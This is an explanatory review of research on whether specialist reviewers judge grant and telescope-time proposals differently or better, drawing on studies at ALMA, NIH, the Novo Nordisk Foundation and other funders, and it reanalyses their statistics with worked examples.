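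ALMA's researchers call this a puzzle and suggest that the keywords are too broad or that some reviewers define their expertise narrowly. The timing may also matter, because reviewers chose keywords before seeing any proposals but rated their knowledge after ranking them. A reviewer who struggles with a badly explained proposal may rank it low and also decide that they don't know the field. In that case the poor explanation, rather than a lack of expertise, causes both the low rank and the low self-rating. The keyword measure avoids this problem, but it mostly identifies reviewers who work on neighbouring topics. Only 24 assignments were wholly unrelated to the reviewer's expertise, too few to show how reviewers rank proposals on topics they don't know.

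Applicants also rated the comments they received. They found comments from reviewers with some knowledge of the field about as helpful as those from people in it, but when a reviewer had little or no knowledge, they were more likely to rate the comment inaccurate than helpful. However, applicants could see the rank beside each comment, and they liked comments less when the rank was poor. The least knowledgeable reviewers gave poorer ranks, so resentment may explain some of the low ratings their comments received.

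In 2025 ALMA tried to remove this bias by having 228 volunteer reviewers rate other people's comments on proposals that the volunteers had also reviewed. Seeing only the text, they rated 54% of the comments as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality, and the ratings hardly depended on how much the writer claimed to know. This is a fairer test of whether a comment is clear and specific, but a weaker test of whether it is correct, because a rater may not know the topic well enough to spot a confident mistake. Applicants usually do, so their earlier ratings shouldn't be dismissed entirely.

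The reviewers had also changed by then. From 2023 ALMA matched them to proposals by computer, using a method that Carpenter, Corvillón and Shah (2024), in *Enhancing Peer Review in Astronomy*, describe. Software sorts the words in all past proposals into 50 topics and gives each new proposal a weight for every topic. A reviewer's profile is the average of the weights for proposals they have worked on. The similarity between the two is

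similarity = (*p* · *r*) ÷ (|*p*| × |*r*|)

where *p* and *r* are the lists of weights for the proposal and the reviewer. It is 1 if the mixture of topics is identical and 0 if they share none, so it is a direct measure of intellectual distance. Suppose there were only three topics and a proposal had weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A reviewer with 0.6, 0.4 and 0 would score 0.94, while one with 0, 0.2 and 0.8 would score 0.06. The program first finds reviewers for the proposals that are hardest to match.

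The share of reviewers who reported expertise in their assigned proposals rose by 20 percentage points, but agreement stayed at 56–57%. This is some evidence that specialists don't agree much more than other reviewers do, though the overall figure could easily hide a modest effect. If two specialists agreed on 60% of pairs and everyone else on 55%, a shift of this size would raise overall agreement by only about one point. Carpenter and Corvillón report agreement by career stage, and find that it hardly varies, but they don't report it by self-rated expertise. ALMA has the records to make that comparison, which would be better than the Norwegian one because all ALMA reviewers use the same format.

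### The Volkswagen Foundation's trial

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, had the same proposals reviewed by fellow applicants and by a panel. Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025), in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?*, report that the applicants recommended ten proposals and the panel eleven, with only three in common. The panel had shortlisted nine of the applicants' ten, so the two groups largely agreed on which proposals were promising and then chose differently among them. Pier's four panels, all made up of established grant holders, differed in much the same way, so the small overlap doesn't show that the applicants chose badly.

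Applicants, panel members and the foundation's staff all worried that some applicants would lack the expertise to review. On average, though, applicants were as confident in their expertise as panel members were. Together, applicants spent a median of about 12 hours reading each proposal, compared with 45 minutes to four hours for the panel. The extra time may have made up for some missing knowledge, but the trial has no independent measure of which proposals deserved the money.

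## A randomised experiment on closeness to the topic and the score given

The Norwegian funders and ALMA tried to match reviewers with proposals they were suited to judge, so specialists and other reviewers may have scored differently partly because they read different proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided this problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research.

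### The competition

The experiment was part of a real grant competition at an American medical school, for research on diseases of the hormone system. The university's president emailed an open call, which brought in 150 proposals, 72 of them from within the university. At this stage, applicants applied individually and only had to propose an idea, in about six pages. The best 12 ideas won $2,500 each and formed the basis for a second round with $1 million in seed grants.

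Boudreau and colleagues invited 180 of the school's most published researchers, 60 in each of three groups. The first group had published on hormone diseases. The second had not, but had written a paper with someone who had. The third had done neither. The 142 researchers who took part had published an average of 101 papers each.

The organisers divided the proposals at random into ten sets of 15 and gave each reviewer one set, also at random. The 142 reviewers produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. They scored each idea's likely impact from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest). They worked alone and did not know who the applicants or the other reviewers were.

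### Measuring distance and novelty

A trained librarian gave each proposal about 12 keywords from the US National Library of Medicine's list of 26,579 terms. Librarians assign the same terms to published medical papers, so the researchers could count how many of a reviewer's papers carried each keyword. They then measured how similar each reviewer's keywords were to each proposal's with the cosine formula that ALMA later used.

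Suppose a diabetes researcher and a bone surgeon both receive a proposal to test whether reducing inflammation in mice protects the cells that make insulin. This example is invented and uses fewer keywords than a real proposal would.

| Keyword | Proposal | Diabetes researcher's papers | Bone surgeon's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Insulin-secreting cells | 1 | 15 | 0 |
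| Inflammation | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mice | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Hip fractures | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Bone density | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The diabetes researcher's similarity to the proposal is 60 ÷ (2 × 32.4), or 0.93. The surgeon's is 5 ÷ (2 × 36.4), or 0.07. The researchers converted such figures into percentiles, from 1% for the closest pairs of reviewer and proposal to 100% for the most distant.

Novelty depends on the proposal alone. A proposal with *N* keywords has *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2 keyword pairs, so 12 keywords make 66 pairs. The researchers calculated the share of pairs whose keywords had never appeared together in any of about 21 million earlier articles, and again converted this share into a percentile.

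The distance measure is based on what reviewers have published, not on what they can discuss. A surgeon who had talked with diabetes researchers for twenty years without writing about diabetes would count as distant, despite having interactional expertise. The second group of reviewers probably included some people like this, but the published comparison combines that group with the third.

Oddly, reviewers who had never published on hormone diseases were, on average, no further from the topic, as measured by keywords, than those who had. Keywords also describe methods, tissues and animals, so the measure may reflect how reviewers work as well as which disease they study.

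### The near reviewer and the far one

To isolate the effect of distance, Boudreau and colleagues fitted the equation

score = proposal's general level + reviewer's general generosity + *β* × distance + error

The first two terms account for differences in proposal quality and reviewer strictness. The researchers estimated *β* at 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5, so the most distant reviewers scored a proposal almost one point higher than the closest ones. Without the adjustment for reviewer strictness, the estimate was 1.10, and reviewers who had never published on hormone diseases gave 0.36 points more on top of the effect of keywords.

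If the diabetes researcher is at the 5th percentile of distance and the surgeon at the 95th, the expected gap between their scores is 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.8 points. If the surgeon gives the proposal a 7, the diabetes researcher's expected score is about 6.2, assuming the two are equally generous in general.

Individual scores vary far more than this, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points even after adjustment for proposals and reviewers. If the remaining variation follows a bell curve, the surgeon would score the proposal higher than the diabetes researcher only about 63% of the time. Boudreau and colleagues call the effect of distance strikingly large, which is fair for a comparison of the two extremes, but distance accounts for only roughly 2% of the remaining variation.

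The effect could still matter to a funder that compares average scores. A proposal on an obscure topic may go entirely to outside reviewers because no specialists are available, and so gain most of a point over an equally good proposal on a popular topic. Adding more outside reviewers would not correct this, because they would all tend to be generous. Boudreau and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for each reviewer's distance from the topic and general strictness.

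They also ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest reviewers' scores. Proposals moved an average of 31.8 places from their positions in the ranking by all reviewers. Two unrelated rankings would differ by an average of about 50 places.

Much of this movement may have nothing to do with closeness. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the average move among *n* proposals is

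*n* × [½ − arcsin((1 + *r*) ÷ 2) ÷ π]

Differences between proposals explained 26% of the variation in scores, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between one reviewer's score and the average of all 14. Ranking each proposal by the score of one randomly chosen reviewer would therefore move proposals by an average of about 32 places, close to the 31.8 the researchers observed. Using three randomly chosen reviewers per proposal would reduce the average move to about 22 places. Unless the expert ranking used several reviewers per proposal, the observed move is poor evidence that specialists rank proposals differently from other people.

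### Noise, self-interest or more faults noticed

Boudreau and colleagues compared three explanations for the lower scores from close reviewers.

Distant reviewers gave higher scores on average than close reviewers, and their scores were no more scattered. The estimates are consistent with the most distant reviewers' errors being up to about 12% larger than the closest reviewers', but not much more. If distance only made reviewers less certain, their errors would be larger but their average score would stay the same. If it also made them cautious, they might mark down what they didn't understand and give lower scores. Everybody's scores were noisy, but these results rule out noise as the reason for the difference in averages.

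Self-interest could raise or lower the scores of close proposals. Reviewers who wanted to promote their own topic would favour close proposals, but this was not the usual pattern. Reviewers who wanted to hold back competitors would mark close proposals down, which fits the results, so the researchers looked for other signs of rivalry. They expected rivals to be especially harsh on the closest proposals, but scores changed steadily with distance. They also expected a few self-interested reviewers to behave differently from the rest, whereas they estimated from their model that about 99% of reviewers were harsher on closer work.

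These are good reasons to doubt that rivalry explains the whole effect. The researchers' other tests are less convincing, because they used only 689 scores, for proposals from within the university, and had margins of error wide enough to hide substantial differences. They found no sign that the effect depended on a reviewer's seniority or gender, or that close reviewers were even harsher on novel proposals, which might threaten them most. Reviewers who can't punish a known rival because names are hidden can still recognise a rival idea.

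Boudreau and colleagues prefer the explanation that specialists notice more, and that much of what they notice is bad. A proposal's promise is usually easy to see because the applicant describes it, but its faults may be visible only to a specialist. A surgeon might see a promising treatment without knowing, as a diabetes researcher would, that the mouse strain develops diabetes unreliably and that an earlier trial of a similar drug failed.

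This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by elimination, since they analysed scores and not the faults reviewers found. Specialists could also have higher standards. Someone who has read hundreds of diabetes proposals may consider this one ordinary, while the surgeon gives it the benefit of the doubt. Lamont's panelists similarly described being harder on work they knew how to judge.

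A trial at three BMJ journals, described in Boudreau's 2026 survey, offers some support for the idea that specialists notice more faults. Rethlefsen and colleagues invited librarians who specialise in literature searches to review a random half of 400 manuscripts that summarised earlier research. Editors were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject these manuscripts than the other half after the first round of review. The librarians may have found faults in the searches that other referees missed. However, their manuscripts also had an extra reviewer, which might have led to more rejections whatever that reviewer's specialty.

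### Whose scores were right

The equation compares reviewers of the same proposal with each other, so the proposal's real quality cancels out. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of distance from the topic without knowing how good any proposal was, but they can't tell which reviewers were more accurate. The surgeon's 7 was too high if the proposal deserved a 6, but if it deserved an 8, both scores were too low and the diabetes researcher's 6.2 was further off.

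Boudreau and colleagues nevertheless argue that specialists were more discerning. They adjusted the closest reviewers' scores for personal strictness and distance from the topic, which should make the ranking less noisy. That ranking then differed more from the one by less expert reviewers, but only among the high-quality proposals. This could be because specialists saw subtle differences that others missed, or because they shared a preference for certain methods.

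The results may not apply to reviewers much further from the topic. Even the bone surgeon in the example is a medical researcher who knows how clinical studies work. The experiment included no physicists, economists or members of the public.

### Lower scores for unusual ideas

Scores rose with novelty up to a point, but fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. After many adjustments, the most novel proposals were estimated to score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, three times the effect of distance. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), reported that a proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower.

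The result about novelty is much less secure than the one about distance. The researchers could decide at random who read a proposal, but not how novel it was. The 2.7-point estimate also rests on at most 72 proposals, and before any adjustments the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 points. The adjustments for the applicant's publications, the topic and features such as the number of references may well have been sensible, but a result that depends so heavily on them needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

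It is also hard to tell prejudice against new ideas from good judgement. Two keywords may never have appeared together because nobody had thought of combining them, or because the combination makes little sense. The 2012 version attributes only a minority of the penalty to reviewers judging novel proposals less feasible. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that reviewers misread unfamiliar ideas by applying what they already know, but accept that novel proposals might have had poorer prospects on average.

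The researchers found no clear difference between how close and distant reviewers treated novelty, although this was one of the imprecise tests. If the penalty for novelty is unfair, bringing in more distant reviewers may therefore not help.

### Self-rated experts in a real funding programme

Stephen Gallo and two colleagues at the American Institute of Biological Sciences found a similar pattern among reviewers who knew the applicants' names. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* analyses 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications with a median budget of $1.4 million. Two reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and rated their own expertise, with 1 again the highest level.

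Reviewers who claimed more expertise gave worse scores, with a difference of 0.84 points across the whole range of self-ratings. But at least 90% of reviewers rated their expertise between 1 and 2, and the expected difference in score between a 1 and a 2 was only about 0.28 points. Adjusting for expertise reduced the unexplained variation in scores by 2.4%, close to the 2% in the randomised experiment.

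The self-ratings can't separate the two kinds of expertise that Collins and Evans describe. A rating from 2.0 to 2.9 was for reviewers who both could use the proposal's techniques with little difficulty and had some contact with people in the area. The next level down, 3.0 to 3.9, was for people who worked outside the area and had little or no such contact. No rating suited a reviewer who talked regularly with the specialists but couldn't do their experiments. Only about 3% of reviews came from people who rated themselves 3.0 or higher, so the programme apparently relied very little on outside reviewers.

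Gallo and colleagues also found that expertise mattered most when both the reviewer and the applicant were junior. An increase of one standard deviation in the reviewer's expertise worsened a senior reviewer's score for a senior applicant by 0.09 points. For a junior reviewer and a junior applicant, their model implies that the score worsened by 0.40 points. They suggest that senior reviewers may balance a proposal's weaknesses against what they know of the applicant. Some evidence from NIH committees even suggests that intellectual ties to committee members help applicants.

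These reviewers were not assigned at random, so the result has other possible explanations. Confident people may both rate themselves highly and criticise freely, or finding several faults may make a reviewer feel more expert.

ALMA's results only partly fit this pattern. Its reviewers with some knowledge of a field were generous, but those with little or none were the harshest. The other two studies included few reviewers that far from the topic. Perhaps reviewers are more generous the further they are from the topic, until they can no longer follow the proposal and mark it down.

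### Filtering and ranking

Boudreau's survey, which includes some experiments that were not fully randomised, treats the 2016 result as a leading example of how much scores depend on who reviews. Boudreau thinks peer review filters better than it ranks, because weak submissions usually violate standards that everyone in a discipline knows, whereas choosing between strong ones takes specialised knowledge and a guess about the future.

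In one study, new reviewers scored 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged. The correlation between the old and new average scores was 0.60 to 0.66, so the two groups recognised some of the same qualities. But the new scores would have changed the funding decision for 25–30% of the proposals. In another experiment, Cobey and colleagues sent a published *Nature* paper to many biomedical journals. Of the 308 that responded, four accepted it and more than 94% rejected it.

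The *Nature* experiment is weak evidence of good filtering, because a journal that rejected nearly everything would also have passed. A fair test has to include work that reviewers ought to accept. Peters and Ceci came closer to a fair test in 1982, when they resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented authors from obscure institutions. Three journals noticed the resubmission, and eight of the other nine rejected the papers. Boudreau points out that such journals rejected about 80% of submissions anyway, and that the invented affiliations and the passage of time could have made the papers look worse. But journals that could reliably recognise acceptable work should have accepted more than one of the nine.

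Some of the apparent agreement about poor work also depends on how researchers measure agreement. Gallo's pairs of reviewers mostly agreed that a poor application should miss the funding line, but their scores differed by about 1.0 points on poor applications, compared with 0.6 on good ones. If the funding line is 2.0, scores of 2.5 and 4.5 count as agreement because both miss it, while scores of 1.6 and 2.1 count as disagreement.

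Boudreau has since become more cautious. The January version of the survey stated that peer review "reliably filters clearly inadequate submissions". A revised abstract calls the claim about filtering a "comparative hypothesis", which seems to describe the evidence better.

If the hypothesis is right, outside reviewers could do much of the filtering, and funders could save specialists for the close decisions. Boudreau also thinks AI could take over many filtering tasks, since people can write down the standards involved, but he doesn't expect it to rank frontier research so easily. The 2016 experiment partly fits this division of labour between outsiders and specialists, because specialists' adjusted rankings diverged from other reviewers' only among the better proposals. But distant reviewers were more generous, so a panel of outsiders using a fixed pass mark would probably let through some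 proposals that specialists would reject.

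## Whether specialists predict better which funded projects succeed

In the randomised experiment, reviewers close to a topic gave lower scores, but the experiment could not show whether those scores were right. To check, researchers need individual reviewers' scores, a measure of how close each reviewer was to the topic, and a record of what the projects later achieved. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) uses all three, with data from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder that mainly supports medical research.

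### Scores and later results at the Novo Nordisk Foundation

Franzoni and colleagues studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals by 72 committee members between 2012 and 2018. About three members scored each proposal from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), working alone before the committee met. The researchers adjusted the scores for how generous the marks were in each funding call, then sorted them into fifths, from best to worst. For the funded projects, they counted the publications that acknowledged the grant, the citations to those publications, and the attention they received in the press, social media and policy documents up to the end of 2023.

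To measure closeness, they used the language model BERT to turn each proposal's title and summary into a list of numbers. They did the same with the titles and abstracts of the reviewer's earlier papers, and compared the two lists with the cosine formula that ALMA uses. In their example, an endocrinologist scores 0.93 for a proposal on treating pre-diabetes in obese patients, 0.78 for one on colorectal cancer and 0.41 for one on brain disorders. The same person can therefore be a specialist for one proposal and an outsider for another. The foundation considered even the most distant reviewers competent in the general area.

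Taken together, the scores hardly predicted results. This changed when Franzoni and colleagues divided the evaluations into quarters by closeness. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how a funded project's output changed when a reviewer's score was one fifth worse.

| Reviewer's closeness to the proposal | Change in publications | Change in citations |
|---|---|---|
| Most distant quarter | +3% | +1% |
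| Second quarter | −13% | −26% |
| Third quarter | −7% | −20% |
| Closest quarter | −21% | −51% |

Franzoni and colleagues also compared the closest quarter of reviewers with everyone else. They report that a score one fifth worse from a close reviewer went with 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. These figures are somewhat too high because they are differences between logarithms reported as percentages. The difference of 0.625 in the natural logarithm of citations means 46% fewer citations (e^(−0.625) is 0.54), and the figure for publications becomes 18%. For all other reviewers, the estimate is 8% fewer citations, with a margin of error from about 19% fewer to 5% more.

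The table and the paper's main model, which treats closeness as a continuous scale, both suggest that reviewers with average expertise predicted success to some extent, although the abstract says they did not. In that model, a score one fifth worse from a reviewer of average closeness was associated with about 27% fewer citations. The advantage probably grows with closeness instead of appearing suddenly in the top quarter.

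Franzoni and colleagues explain why expertise close to a proposal's topic might help reviewers judge it. Suppose a proposal claims that its method is the best way to solve a problem. A reviewer who knows the method but not the field can tell whether the method would work, but only someone who also knows the field can tell whether it is better than other groups' approaches, which the proposal may not mention.

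The committees seem to have recognised this advantage. In the model of funding decisions, a change in a close reviewer's score had about a fifth more influence than the same change in another reviewer's score. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* also had more influence, but their scores predicted results no better than other reviewers' scores. This is some of the clearest evidence that panels defer to both knowledge and prestige.

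### Results that exist only for funded projects

The foundation funded about one proposal in six, and the rejected projects have no results to compare with their scores. This can make reviewers look worse than they are. For example, a reviewer might give two proposals poor scores. One is ordinary and gets rejected. The other gets funded because the rest of the committee notices its striking early data, and it does well. Only the funded project has a result, and that result makes the reviewer's poor score look like a mistake.

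Franzoni and colleagues used a two-step correction devised by the economist James Heckman. The first step estimates each proposal's chance of funding from its scores and other known facts. The second step predicts the project's results from the score, along with an extra term:

λ = φ(*z*) ÷ Φ(*z*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the estimated chance of funding, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. A proposal with a 50% chance has a λ of 0.80, while one with a 5% chance has a λ of 2.06. A proposal funded despite a low estimated chance probably had merits that the known facts don't show, and the extra term adjusts the model for them.

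The correction works best with a factor that affects the chance of funding but has nothing to do with how good the research is. Franzoni and colleagues chose the reviewer's workload, which ranged from 1 to 189 applications in a month. They argue that a heavy workload makes a reviewer's scores noisier but can't affect the research itself.

This choice is questionable. In the model, a heavier workload reduces the share of proposals that get funded, which noisier scores would not do by themselves. A busy month mostly means that many people have applied, and popular calls may attract different kinds of applicants. The researchers adjusted for the type of grant and the competition in each call, which should remove part of this problem. They also found that close reviewers had the same advantage without the correction, so the result doesn't depend on workload alone.

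Two other weaknesses are harder to assess. Program officers chose the reviewers, so reviewers close to a topic may have received mainstream proposals whose results were easier to predict. Franzoni and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing each reviewer's scores on topics close to their own with their scores on more distant ones. The results also come from 2,495 evaluations of about 1,000 funded projects, so the same project often counts two or three times, and the margins of error are too narrow unless they allow for this.

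### Whether close reviewers overrate what they like

Scores can predict results and still be too high. Franzoni and colleagues therefore also measured how far each score was from the project's eventual rank:

error = |fifth in which the project finished − fifth in which the reviewer placed it|

A reviewer who places a project in the top fifth when it finishes in the fourth fifth has an error of 3. Close reviewers' errors in predicting citations averaged 1.92, compared with 1.65 for other reviewers. Franzoni and colleagues conclude that specialists are accurate when they oppose a project but make large errors when they support one.

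For comparison with these errors, suppose the scores were guesses, unrelated to results, and funded projects were spread evenly over the five ranks. A top score would then be wrong by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 places equally often, or 2.0 places on average. A middle score would be wrong by only 1.2 places on average, because it can't be off by more than 2.

| Fifth in which the reviewer placed the project | Error from guessing | Close reviewers' error | Other reviewers' error | Evaluations by close reviewers |
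|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 2.0 | 2.20 | 1.97 | 413 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 195 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 60 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 8 |
| 5 (worst) | 2.0 | 0.83 | 2.10 | 6 |

The claim that specialists are accurate when they score a project poorly rests on only 14 evaluations by close reviewers, shown in the last two rows. These cases were also unusual because the foundation funded the projects despite a specialist's poor score.

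Close reviewers seem to have overrated some work. The projects they placed in the top fifth earned about a third fewer citations than the projects other reviewers placed there, and about a quarter fewer after allowing for differences between fields. But in the table, their error on top scores is only 0.2 places larger than guessing would produce. When Franzoni and colleagues adjusted the citation figures for the applicant, the grant and the reviewer, the gap between the two groups' top-fifth projects shrank to about 8%. Their adjusted analysis of errors still shows overrating by close reviewers, so the two methods give different pictures of how serious it was.

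They suggest that specialists may exaggerate the importance of their own field, favour proposals that confirm what they already believe, or deliberately promote weak projects in their area. They found no sign that specialists were backing riskier ideas. If specialists tend to overrate their own topic, asking several of them will not correct this, because averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person.

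### Knowledge and favouritism at NIH

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li found that NIH reviewers were both better informed about projects in their own area and more biased in favour of them. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), describes the method in detail. Li used 93,558 R01 applications reviewed in more than 2,000 study section meetings between 1992 and 2005. NIH had destroyed the individual scores, but she had each application's final result and the names of everyone who attended the meetings.

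Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get cited more, and their applications may succeed simply because they are good. To account for this, she used the difference between study sections' permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who come when needed and have less influence. Suppose two permanent members have cited one applicant, and two temporary members at the same meeting have cited another. The applicants are probably about equally prominent, but the reviewers who know the first applicant's work have more influence.

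The comparison would be less fair if permanent members were better scientists with better judgment about whom to cite. Li reports that the two groups have similar qualifications, but the online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows statistically significant differences in their publication and citation records. In such a large sample, even a small difference would be significant.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. R01 applicants have to present substantial early results, and she told Kellogg Insight, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that they tend to publish this work even if NIH turns them down. She looked for papers by the applicant that matched the title of the application and appeared within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She used citations to these papers to measure the quality of both funded and rejected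 applications.

In simplified form, her equation is

chance of funding = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × related + *d* × (quality × related)

If related reviewers help everyone in their area regardless of quality, *c* is positive, which Li interprets as favouritism. If the committee distinguishes good from bad applications more sharply when it includes related reviewers, *d* is positive, which she interprets as knowledge.

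In an invented example, a committee without related reviewers funds 30% of strong applications and 20% of weak ones. With a related reviewer, it funds 36% of the strong ones and still 20% of the weak ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the average chance of funding rises from 25% to 28% because the reviewer favours related work. The gap between strong and weak widens from 10 points to 16 because the reviewer's knowledge helps the committee tell them apart. Strong applicants gain from both effects. For weak applicants, the favouritism and the sharper scrutiny cancel out, so they might not notice either.

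A related reviewer can also help an applicant without favouritism, because a committee may be more willing to fund a good project when somebody can vouch for it with confidence. Li's full equation includes terms for how selective the committee was, to avoid mistaking this effect for bias.

In the 2013 draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would. About a quarter of applications were funded, so if the 3.1% is a relative increase, it amounts to less than one percentage point. The link between quality and funding was more than 50% stronger for applicants with at least one related permanent member.

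Li estimated that removing the influence of these relationships would lower the quality of NIH-funded research by 2–3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports about 3% for the published version. That loss is small given how much effort NIH puts into finding specialists. But study sections without related reviewers would still consist of biomedical scientists, so the estimate is of little use for predicting what would happen if NIH replaced them with people from much more distant fields.

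Her measure may also make the specialists look like better judges than they are. Well-known scientists tend to attract citations whatever they publish, a pattern called the Matthew effect. If committees favour well-known applicants, later citations will make the favouritism look justified, and Li accepts that this could lead her to underestimate bias. Her measure also comes from research that was mostly finished before the review. The reviewers had read about some of it in the application, so recognising its quality was easier than predicting the results of future experiments.

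### Generous to the applicant, harsh on the topic

Li's reviewers favoured work in their own area, while reviewers in Boudreau's experiment gave harsher scores to proposals close to their own expertise. Boudreau's reviewers didn't know who the applicants were, which made it hard to favour colleagues. This can't fully explain the difference, because reviewers at the American Institute of Biological Sciences knew the applicants' names and were still harsher on topics they knew well.

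A better explanation may be that the studies measured different kinds of closeness. Boudreau's keywords and the Institute's self-ratings measure how well a reviewer knows the topic. Li's citations show that a reviewer knows the applicant's own work and has found it worth using. A diabetes researcher could be hard on most diabetes proposals, having seen many fail, and still support the few people whose papers she relies on. Study section members also divide money among research areas, which gives them a reason to argue for their own. Boudreau's reviewers scored proposals alone and had no colleagues to persuade.

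The Novo Nordisk results fit this explanation only partly. Franzoni and colleagues measured closeness to the topic, yet close reviewers were slightly more generous, giving an average placing of 2.85 compared with 3.01 from the others. But the reviewers knew the applicants' names, and 58% of them worked in Denmark, where people in the same specialty probably often know each other. Program officers also chose which reviewers read which applications. To settle the question, a study would have to vary closeness to the topic and knowledge of the applicant separately.

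A specialist who scores every proposal one point lower than other reviewers do can still rank the proposals correctly. A funder therefore cannot judge how well reviewers rank proposals by how harsh or generous their scores are.

### A trial that matches reviewers at random

Franzoni (2025) has since designed an experiment to avoid the problem of program officers choosing the reviewers, and registered the plan in December 2025 as *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*. The experiment first checks how closely the papers of volunteers who publish biomedical research match a set of proposals. Those who qualify are at least minimally competent and have at least one close match and one distant match. They are then randomly assigned to receive either a close or a distant match.

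The volunteers predict the project's results, including publications, citations, mentions in the media and policy documents, clinical collaborations and inventions. The study's main outcome is the error in these predictions. Franzoni also plans to test whether a group's average prediction is more accurate than its members' individual predictions, and how this depends on the group's size and expertise.

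The researchers plan to collect at least 490 observations and hope for about twice as many. They expect nearly half the volunteers to drop out. The trial is designed to detect a difference of 0.1 in prediction error, a little over a third of the expected standard deviation of 0.27. It might miss a smaller advantage for specialists, which could still be worth having.

In *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) invited other people to forecast the trial's results. They noted that studies of forecasting in other areas have generally found little or no advantage from knowing the topic. The trial was due to run until mid-March 2026, but they do not appear to have published any results by early October.

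When the trial's results come, they will be better evidence of what specialists know than of how they behave on a panel, because nobody's funding depends on the predictions and the volunteers have no reason to help a friend or hold back a rival. The distant reviewers work in the same broad field as the close ones, so the trial can't show how well someone from another field, such as a physicist, would predict.

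### Whether NIH panel scores predict anything

Researchers also disagree about whether the final scores from NIH panels, whose members include both specialists and non-specialists, predict what a project will produce. Several early studies found no relationship. Danielle Li and Leila Agha later analysed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that the scores did predict what projects produced. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints their 2015 paper with explanatory notes.

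NIH gives each application a percentile, from 0 (best) to 100, that ranks it against others reviewed by the same study section. Among grants from the same section and year, Li and Agha found that a percentile one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) was associated with 19.6% fewer citations. To test whether reviewers were just rewarding an impressive record, they adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications and citations, previous grants, degrees, experience and university. The figure fell only to 14.8%. Reviewers apparently learned something that these facts did not show, though it could have come from knowing the applicant as well as from reading the proposal.

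Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They considered only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, arguing that NIH now rarely funds applications with worse scores. Among these grants, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

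These two results are compatible. In Fang's analysis, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a 10-point difference corresponds to 96 citations. That is a substantial difference between averages, since the average grant in the full data had 291 citations. But the standard deviation across grants was 574, so the score is a very weak predictor of any one grant's citations.

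Fang and colleagues go too far when they say that scores can't identify the more productive grants between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. Part of their evidence is that grants with neighbouring scores did not differ significantly. With about 5,000 grants at each percentile, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 11 citations between neighbouring percentiles, so a real difference of 9.6 would usually go undetected, even if such differences added up across the range.

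However, some of the apparent trend may have nothing to do with reviewers. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH became more selective, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of each award. Li and Agha did, and the trend remained, which is the best reason to believe it is real.

Fang and colleagues suggest having reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and then choosing among them by lottery. If NIH had money for half of these, the projects chosen by lottery would have an average percentile of about 10 instead of 5. By Fang's estimate, each grant would then produce about 48 fewer citations, or roughly a sixth of the average. A funder might accept that loss to save reviewers' time or to give unusual ideas a better chance.

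### Ranking applicants without reading the full proposal

In 2018, the Dutch Research Council tested whether its panelists needed the full proposals in a competition for €800,000 grants for early-career researchers. In the social sciences and humanities, 182 people applied, and 58 panelists scored them as usual. The council also recruited 41 shadow panelists, whose scores had no effect on the decisions. Half of them, chosen at random, received the full proposals and the applicants' CVs, while the rest received only the CVs and a one-paragraph summary of each project.

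The researchers took pairs of applications and checked whether a shadow panelist and a regular panelist preferred the same one. Shadow panelists with the full proposals agreed with the regular panelists 58.9% of the time, and those with only CVs and summaries agreed 55.2% of the time, a difference well within chance. Panelists also scored the proposal separately. On that score, a shadow panelist and a regular panelist who had both read the full proposals preferred the same one only 53.4% of the time.

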